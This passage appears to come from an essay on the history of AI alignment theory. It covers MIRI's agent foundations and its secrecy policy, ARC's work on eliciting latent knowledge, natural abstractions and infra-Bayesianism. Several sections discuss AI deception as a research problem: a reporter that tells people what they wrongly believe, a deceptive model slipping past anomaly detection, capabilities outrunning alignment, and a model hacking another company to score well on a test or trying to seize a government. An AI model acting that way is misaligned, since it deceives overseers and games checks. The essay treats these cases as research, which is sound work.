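In the autumn of 2018 Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski restated much of the programme in a series of illustrated posts, which MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* reported. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), contrasts two kinds of agent. The usual theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world, larger than it, and acts on it through fixed controls. A real agent is a physical part of its world. It cannot hold a complete model of that world, it must reason about itself, and its own parts may work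 against each other.

One of their puzzles shows how an agent can go wrong when it reasons about itself. An agent may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program and chooses by looking for proofs of what each choice would bring. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second, because logicians count an "if … then" statement as true when its first part is false. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this too, and by a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" can also prove $P$. If the agent finds this proof first, it will take the five.

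It is unclear what "if I took the ten" means for an agent whose program determines that it will not. *Embedded Agency* surveys such obstacles but solves few of them. It gave newcomers a plain-language list of what the school did not understand.

Later work has examined some of the school's assumptions. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is modelled as separate from the world it acts on. An obvious repair is to have it predict its own actions by the same method it uses for everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it, and sets out to analyse it rigorously. The worst case is hard to rule out, because the agent's past actions may give it nothing reliable to learn from. In a larger field, somebody would probably have written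 a thesis on this much earlier.

### Research behind closed doors

By then MIRI had a second line of research. In 2017 it announced new directions that it would pursue alongside agent foundations. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted a new basis for optimisation, meaning a general way for a computer to search for good solutions, that people could understand from the start. It would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments. MIRI tested ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell. Soares thought ordinary good engineers could contribute, so MIRI relaxed its demands about taste a little and tried to hire many more people.

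He also announced that most new results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody specifically decided to release them. He argued that an insight into safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI faster, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. He said that researchers who worried about this had been avoiding whole areas of thought, and that they reported thinking more freely when their work was kept private. He added that writing for outsiders took time, and that outsiders who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose. He compared the unfinished work with Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

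Soares acknowledged that keeping research private would make it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new people, get useful criticism from outside researchers and raise money. He expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full. The comparison with Faraday is incomplete, because Faraday published his experiments for decades, which allowed other physicists to repeat them and Maxwell to learn from them.

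One reader of MIRI's announcement thought its policy of withholding research was sensible, partly because of a passage by Grothendieck about solitude. However, Grothendieck did his best-known work in a seminar that outsiders attended. MIRI's policy resembled the situation of Brentano's pupils, who had to defend views that no outsider could look up, but it went further because MIRI's own staff chose to withhold the work.

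### The failed push of 2017–2020

The new directions did not last. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares stated that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Two years earlier he had written that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon. MIRI spent a little over 7.4 million dollars in 2020.

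Leaders rarely say so plainly that their own programme has failed. Severi never did this with the completeness theorem. But most of the work stayed private, so outsiders could not learn which ideas had been tried or help decide between Soares's three explanations.

Agent foundations did not end with this statement, though people sometimes read it that way. The failed project was the mostly private search for a new basis for optimisation. Garrabrant and Demski's public work continued, and in the same update MIRI named Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames and a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel as its most interesting public results of the year. A Cartesian frame describes a situation as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possible states as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. The same world can be divided into agent and environment in many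 ways, so researchers can study the boundary that the usual theory takes for granted.

### The end of the team

In 2023 MIRI's leaders decided that technical work was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and they made it their priority to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI improved they had become steadily more pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funds, but decided against both.

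Several online commenters on the announcement thought the split might be healthy, since the researchers could choose their own agenda and would no longer depend on an organisation that had lost hope in them. Someone helping the team find a new home reported that its members had not yet settled on a leader or a common programme. A MIRI employee told another critic that he was glad the work existed, but that the leadership had too little hope in it to keep paying for it.

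In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The process leading to that decision had taken up much of his research time that year. Colleagues inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he asked readers to support him with monthly donations.

He meant to continue what he calls the tiling agents programme, which asks when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties and, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. The programme extends the 2014 problem of trust in successors to the question of when people can trust an AI. Secrecy had left him feeling burned out. He thought it had slowed MIRI down because secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, whereas Soares had expected the policy to speed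 MIRI up. People at MIRI had always had the idea that a good enough result would lead to something, but he said it "was unclear, at least to me" what that would be.

His account deserves weight because he worked under the policy for years, though he wrote it just after losing his job. It also shows that the team did not simply follow its leaders' views. Brentano's followers in Prague changed their views when he changed his, but when Soares and Yudkowsky gave up hope in agent foundations, the researchers lost their salaries and kept working on the same problems.

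The school's members have since scattered. Demski was still working on trust between agents in 2025, and Garrabrant left to work independently. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, now promotes research on human genetic enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares also see as a possible way to get people clever enough to solve alignment. Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, both on the 2020 staff, moved to experiments on existing AI systems. Hubinger leads a team at the AI company Anthropic, and Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory.

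MIRI now mainly campaigns. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, and MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. At the end of 2025, MIRI expected its spending for the year to total about $7.1 million, which funded a communications team of about seven, the governance team and a small amount of technical research. It planned to hire more campaign staff in 2026.

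### How far newcomers deferred to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post suggesting that humanity would almost certainly not solve alignment and should try to "die with dignity". The post alarmed many readers who were new to the subject. That June Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher in Oxford, replied with an essay arguing that people forming a view of AI risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other clever person who had thought about AI for a long time.

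Garfinkel pointed to Yudkowsky's record, in which he saw a pattern of dramatic and overconfident forecasts. Around 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to threaten human extinction. In 2001 he thought that his own small group might build a smarter-than-human AI within about a decade. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that one project could leap ahead of the world without much computing power, but progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel did not claim that the list was balanced or that the danger from AI was small.

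Defenders objected that Yudkowsky made the earliest forecasts when he was about twenty and later renounced them in public. This is a good defense of his 1999 forecasts but a weaker one of those from 2008. Others argued that a list of failed forecasts is the wrong test. Yudkowsky saw that advanced AI would matter, and might be dangerous, when almost no academics took the idea seriously, and a reader who had followed his general outlook in 2005 would have been better prepared than one who followed most experts. This success is a reason to listen to his arguments, but it gives less support to his estimate that disaster is nearly certain, since many people who share the general worry put the chance much lower.

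The dispute resumed in 2025, when the book was published. Clara Collier, reviewing it in the magazine *Asterisk*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks would lead to powerful AI, and that his conclusions stayed the same after they did. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the kind of AI. On this view, Yudkowsky could be wrong about the route to superintelligence without this affecting his prediction of the outcome, just as someone playing a much stronger chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

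The comparison works only if we already know that the machine is playing against us. The dispute is over whether trained neural networks will have goals opposed to human ones, and the answer may well depend on how people build them. Collier suggested, for instance, that systems trained on human writing might absorb human values. MIRI's writers had considered this objection and rejected it, so the disagreement is about their reasons, which a newcomer can read and judge.

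It is harder to measure how many newcomers simply took Yudkowsky's word. Most of the evidence is impressions and online arguments, which over-represent people with strong feelings about him. MIRI's own staff did not all defer to him. In 2020 Hubinger was publishing comparisons of proposals based on ordinary machine learning, although the leadership was openly pessimistic about that approach. But Yudkowsky and Soares set MIRI's research priorities, and while most of that research was private, newcomers could find out whether it was going well only by asking them.

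## Alignment theory around Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy

Three other founders have set much of the agenda for the rest of alignment theory. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that tries to find out what a neural network has learned. John Wentworth studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. Vanessa Kosoy tries to prove guarantees about machines that learn. Kosoy had some support from MIRI, but all three chose their own problems.

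### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI operates its many locks and devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the recent camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best.

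Some plans would fool the camera, for example by letting a thief leave a fake diamond on the pedestal. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to work out that the real diamond will be gone, but the footage doesn't show this. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such facts.

The obvious method is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions about simple plans that people fully understand. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. Suppose the predictor has one variable for what is at each point in the room, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is. A "direct translator" searches the points, finds the diamond and reports its position. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two agree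 whenever the person is right, so they score equally well in training. If a plan fools people into believing the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training data make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistake.

ARC worked on the problem as a game in which a builder proposed a way to train the reporter and a breaker described a possible world where it would fail. That world did not have to be likely, because ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case. Anyone who understood the rules could play, and a good counterexample was enough to reject a proposal without an experiment. But a method might survive only because the breaker ran out of ideas.

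In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or at least to understanding what made it so difficult. ELK still has no general solution. EleutherAI, an open research group, took it up as an empirical project. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the usual way to find out what a language model believes is some variation on asking it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as convincing philosophy but hard to translate into experiments on current models.

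### From reports to explanations

ARC's next idea, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to look at why the predictor expects to see a diamond. In the same vault example, the diamond normally appears on camera because it is there. If researchers could explain the predictor's expectation in ordinary cases, they could check whether the same explanation covers a new plan. If the diamond appears for some other reason, the system should raise an alarm.

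Such a check needs an exact account of what counts as an explanation. A full mathematical proof about a large network is out of reach, so ARC studies heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them. In 2025 it reorganised its research around the more specific aim of predicting a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling*, a post by a researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022, reports that the group then made its fastest progress since that year.

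Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, explained the approach in 2026 with an example from number theory. The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ (a little over a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd one, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

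ARC's "mechanistic" estimators do not make that assumption. They start from the heuristic that the scores balance and that one score carries no information about another. The 1,000 numbers then change only their own contribution, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or practically zero. This is much closer to the truth here because the two kinds of number are almost equally common.

ARC holds that whenever a heuristic fails, there is a reason that someone can find and give to the estimator as advice. Mathematicians call a similar belief the no-coincidence principle, but it is taken on faith. Winer also admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic."

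### Beating random sampling

ARC's main theorem concerns a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number in the result. A common choice is to keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average after this step is exactly

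$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma,$$

so nobody has to run anything to find it. In a wide network each input to the next layer is a sum of many terms, which makes it nearly bell-shaped. An estimator can therefore follow the averages and correlations from layer to layer. For more accuracy it also follows higher-order quantities, called cumulants, that measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve.

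Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved how much this saves. To get a typical error of $\varepsilon$, sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and each run takes about $n^2$ steps. Their method needs about

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{steps instead of}\quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

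when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. It is therefore faster by a factor of $n$, apart from constants. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between the layers. The experiments used the function that removes negative numbers. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage also grew as the events it was estimating became rarer. This matters for safety, because a disaster that happens once in a billion runs will probably never turn up in a sample.

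The methods are weaker on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, a method that follows cumulants up to order $K$ has a mean squared error of at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. With width 256 and $K = 3$, the factor $(L/n)^K$ is about 1/262,000 for 4 layers and 1/64 for 64 layers. AIcrowd, which hosts a public contest based on the paper, tells entrants that the methods break down as depth grows.

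The contest is a much better way to check ARC's work than the builder and breaker game. Each entrant's program receives a network's weights and predicts its average behaviour, and the organisers can run the network to see which prediction was closest. Someone who has never heard of ARC's diamond example can now show that ARC's algorithm is not the best. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

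However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. To handle trained networks, ARC needs a way to describe the structure that training adds. Winer wrote that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The theorem is solid, but no one has turned mechanistic anomaly detection, the step that would protect the diamond, into a well-defined conjecture.

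Finished networks may not always have readable structure. Cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would. ARC therefore hopes to record each structure as training adds it to the weights.

### An employee who could not explain the agenda

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and volunteered to write public accounts of its plans, but he kept postponing them. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recalls that he never managed to describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. After leaving, he published his own account with ARC's support, although by then he was very sceptical of the programme. If a full-time researcher could not reconstruct the founders' reasoning in fifteen months, outsiders had little chance of judging it.

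His main objection concerned facts that have no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" follows "Barack", and anyone explaining the model's success has to accept this as a plain fact about its data. But then it is unclear why they could not also accept "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a plain fact, which could let a deceptive model go undetected.

Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, at first replied that a framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even without solving this, but later conceded that ARC could not avoid the question in any realistic application. In 2026 Christiano gave a more definite answer. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and takes only facts about the outside data as given, preferring the simplest ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves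 well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. Christiano's answer makes the plan clearer but harder to achieve, because ARC can no longer set aside awkward behaviour inside a network as inexplicable.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, with Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written after his return, Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that the same kind of search that trains a network could also explain its behaviour.

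He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. His 2021 hope for ELK also had a deadline, but ARC now has a numerical target, so it will be much easier to tell whether it has missed.

### Alice, Bob and the green lines

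Wentworth's problem resembles the difficulty with the reporter. An AI might use concepts that match none of ours, and then nobody could tell it what to value. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learn similar concepts because the world itself makes certain summaries useful.

The post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture. Once someone knows the green lines, Alice's picture gives no further help in predicting Bob's. Wentworth calls a summary with both properties a natural latent, where "latent" means a hidden variable behind the observations.

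Now suppose another observer summarises what the pictures share in a different way, and that the pictures are independent given this summary, $N$. Then, given $N$, the green lines read off Alice's picture must be independent of those read off Bob's. But they are the same lines, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so $N$ must determine the green lines. By the same reasoning, the green lines determine any summary that can be read off either picture. Two observers who both use natural latents can therefore translate each other's summaries, even if their minds work differently.

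*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee a translation between those variables and proves that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions do.

Real concepts fit these conditions only roughly, so a looser version does not require each picture to fix the summary exactly. The online introduction to *Natural Latents* originally reported a proof that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too. That result would have allowed the theorem to be stated for strict latents without losing generality, but a later update reported a fatal flaw in the proof. The theorem for strict latents still holds, but it is less clear how much of the world it describes.

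*Natural Abstractions*, a long review by three researchers outside Wentworth's project, separates his main claims, formally proves several results and criticises the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. One of the results is his Telephone Theorem. When information passes down a long chain of systems, each piece is, in the limit, either preserved perfectly or lost. The reviewers had to supply a full proof, which suggests that Wentworth's own posts were hard to check.

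Some relevant experimental evidence came from outside the group. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks trained on different data and tasks represent the world more similarly as they grow. This fits the hypothesis, but the similarity may simply reflect similar training methods, and the result concerns only neural networks.

The survey *Natural abstractions* puts the agenda's workforce at one to ten full-time equivalents. Wentworth and David Lorell remain at the centre. Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory of concepts, which Abram Demski has explained, and Scott Garrabrant and colleagues have studied how causes relate at different levels of description. Demski and Garrabrant both came from MIRI's now-closed agent foundations team. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to dependency charts, consists of boxes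 joined by wires. He would like to prove that this format suits every high-level description, or to find the format that does.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy calls her research program the learning-theoretic agenda. In learning theory, a branch of computer science, researchers prove how fast an algorithm's results approach those of the best strategy it could have followed. She wants guarantees of this kind for agents in complicated worlds, as a basis for proving that an AI will do what its users want.

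The standard theory of learning from evidence assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. This cannot hold for an AI that is a small part of the world it studies. With Alex Appel, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In mathematical terms, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is best:

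$$\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{payoff of } a].$$

Suppose a machine prints an endless string of 0s and 1s. Every second digit is 0, and a process too complicated for the agent to model produces the others. Before each digit the agent may bet one pound at even odds or pass. Its hypothesis is that every second digit is 0, and it assumes nothing about the rest. In the worst case any bet on the other digits loses, so it passes on those and wins a pound every second turn. An ordinary reasoner with no correct hypothesis has no such guarantee, and could wrongly conclude that losing bets are worth making.

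The theory also handles a well-known puzzle about prediction. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to also take a second box, which always holds a thousand. Kosoy and Appel treat the prediction as the unknown. They give the agent an infinite reward in any world where the predictor turns out to be wrong, so such a world can never be the worst case. The worst remaining case is a million dollars if the agent takes only the closed box and a thousand if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box, without being told that its choice caused anything. The infinite reward is a mathematical trick, though, and it takes some argument to show that it represents what we mean by a reliable predictor.

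One extension of the theory describes agents that care which computations the world carries out. It allows only goals under which running one more computation never makes things worse, so such an agent could not want to prevent a computation just because it amounts to somebody's suffering. This is a serious defect in a theory meant to describe human values.

Kosoy and Appel have since proved performance guarantees for the case where an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it can only partly describe. Learning theorists can check this work by the ordinary standards of their field. It is harder to judge whether the work will be relevant to the systems that companies build, because those systems are very different from the theory's agents.

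### What a machine could check

The flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof is the kind a proof assistant would catch. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the check does not depend on anyone's sympathy with the author's outlook. ARC's researchers already use AI systems extensively in their technical work, and in 2026 Christiano was hiring someone to automate more of it. If AI systems become good at writing formal proofs, a small theory group could have its theorems checked without waiting for an expert to take an interest.

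A proof assistant can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is about the right thing. Nobody can check whether an estimator is "mechanistic" until the word is defined, and a correct proof about natural latents would not show that "human values" is one. Christiano himself expects that conceptual research by AI systems may for some time be "slop", shaped to look good in the short term. AI help will therefore remove errors in proofs sooner than errors in choosing what to define and prove, and most disputes about these three programmes concern those choices.

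### Learning from a mentor

Newcomers to these problems now often apply to MATS, a fellowship that began in connection with Stanford and places scholars with established researchers. Scholars work full time for about ten weeks. In the winter of 2022–23 they met their mentors weekly, attended seminars and workshops, and could get help from staff when their research stalled. Cohorts have grown from a few dozen people in 2022 to around a hundred.

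The theory mentors look for unusual people. In its description of Demski's group, MATS tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. They need both because a strong philosopher with little mathematics might struggle to produce proofs, while a strong mathematician with no philosophy might not know which theorems are worth proving. Demski tells scholars where his research stands, hears what interests them, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. ARC also takes scholars.

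The MATS fellowship brings pupils into research much as Twardowski and Luzin did, but far more quickly. Most of its alumni have stayed in AI safety, but without knowing how many kept their mentor's topic, one cannot tell whether the fellowship spreads a few founders' agendas or launches new ones.

### Refine

Adam Shimi, who led a research team at the London company Conjecture, thought in 2022 that the field had too few kinds of ideas. None of the existing approaches looked like a full solution, and he believed progress on hard questions usually comes from many people attacking them from different sides. Newcomers could get feedback from almost no one except the few established researchers, so they adopted those researchers' view of the problem before forming their own. He also thought false beliefs about entry requirements, such as having to read everything first, put people off.

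From August to October 2022, Shimi ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce researchers with agendas as distinctive as Wentworth's, Christiano's or Kosoy's. Its five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas, discussed the ideas' assumptions and weaknesses with Shimi, and wrote them up or dropped them. He acted as a general critic instead of assigning his own topics. Wentworth and Kosoy were among the researchers who agreed to judge the results.

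By Shimi's test, none of the five participants succeeded. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different from existing ones, and a third was still working one out. The fourth had found an opportunity in organising the field, and the fifth felt they needed more training. The participants posted about 25 pieces on the Alignment Forum and said they would highly recommend the programme.

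Shimi thought he had recruited from too narrow a pool. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for people already interested in the subject, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. He also thought he should have given more weight to independence when choosing people and taught a more detailed picture of the alignment problem at the start.

He did not run a second cohort because doing it properly would have taken more effort, and MATS was growing and seemed willing to use some of his ideas. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hard question to others and he preferred to work on it himself.

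One reader noted in the comments that MATS taught quite differently from Refine. Shimi had earlier described MATS as an accelerated doctorate in an established agenda, which was what he had wanted to avoid. He replied that he had passed on his ideas about the value of productive mistakes but did not expect MATS to reach very different kinds of people.

Five people over three months provide little evidence. Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy took years to develop their agendas, and someone starting a new one may appear to have failed after ten weeks. Still, the result suggests that removing a mentor's influence is not enough to produce originality.

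There is also a good argument for apprenticeship. Matolcsi's experience shows how much of a theoretical programme is known only to its founders. A newcomer who reads only the posts may spend a year on an idea that ARC dropped after an afternoon. The director of MATS wrote that it did not aim to maximise originality, because good new research also depends on broad knowledge, technical depth and careful reasoning. Another participant in that discussion argued that with little time and few people, five to seven approaches are enough and most effort should go into developing them. This is persuasive if at least one of the existing approaches can work, which is disputed.

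### Soares reviews the field

In 2022 Soares, then MIRI's director, reviewed the main proposals and argued that most do not address the central problem. He expected AI systems' abilities to suddenly generalise far beyond their training while their good behaviour did not, an event he called the sharp left turn. He compared this to human evolution, which gave people desires that led them to have children, until they became clever enough to invent birth control.

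Soares made three objections to ELK. First, an AI's new abilities might not come from the training process, just as most human knowledge comes from culture rather than genes, so correcting the system through training might not affect them. Second, the AI might invent concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. Third, a reporter capable enough to interpret them would have gone through the same change as the AI, so its developers would not know whether it was still honest.

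He was kinder to Wentworth. He thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was probably false in the way that mattered, but that if it were true and Wentworth succeeded, the work would solve a big part of the problem. He said something similar of Kosoy and Garrabrant, though he expected their kind of research to take a century at the pace of the previous decade. He wanted many more attempts of this sort, and wrote that he might start to like the odds if two hundred people were working on a hundred fairly unrelated agendas.

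Soares wrote most of the survey as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman answered in their own words. They were training image classifiers to detect when their examples fit two different rules, such as a smiling face with the word "sad" written on it, and to ask a person which rule to use. Armstrong said that, after years of work, philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for the moment and that experiments would now produce the theory. Gorman argued that if nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, researchers have to reduce the problem to something they can study today. Soares thought the technique was useful but did not see how it would help direct a much more intelligent system toward any goal at all.

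The strongest reply to Soares is that his "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outpace its good behaviour, may not happen. Most of his objections are irrelevant to someone who expects the two to improve together. Soares answered that this only denies the problem, but denying it is a sufficient reply if the problem does not exist. He also said that his view predicts little further warning before the turn, which makes it hard to test in advance.

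In 2026 Christiano concedes part of Soares's argument. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and runs ARC as a backup for that case. But he expects the breakdown to be gradual. He sees no conceptual leap between a model that hacks into another company to score well on a test and one that would try to take over a government. If he is right, methods that explain today's networks have a fair chance of working on later ones. The next year at ARC will give some evidence about whether such methods can be found.
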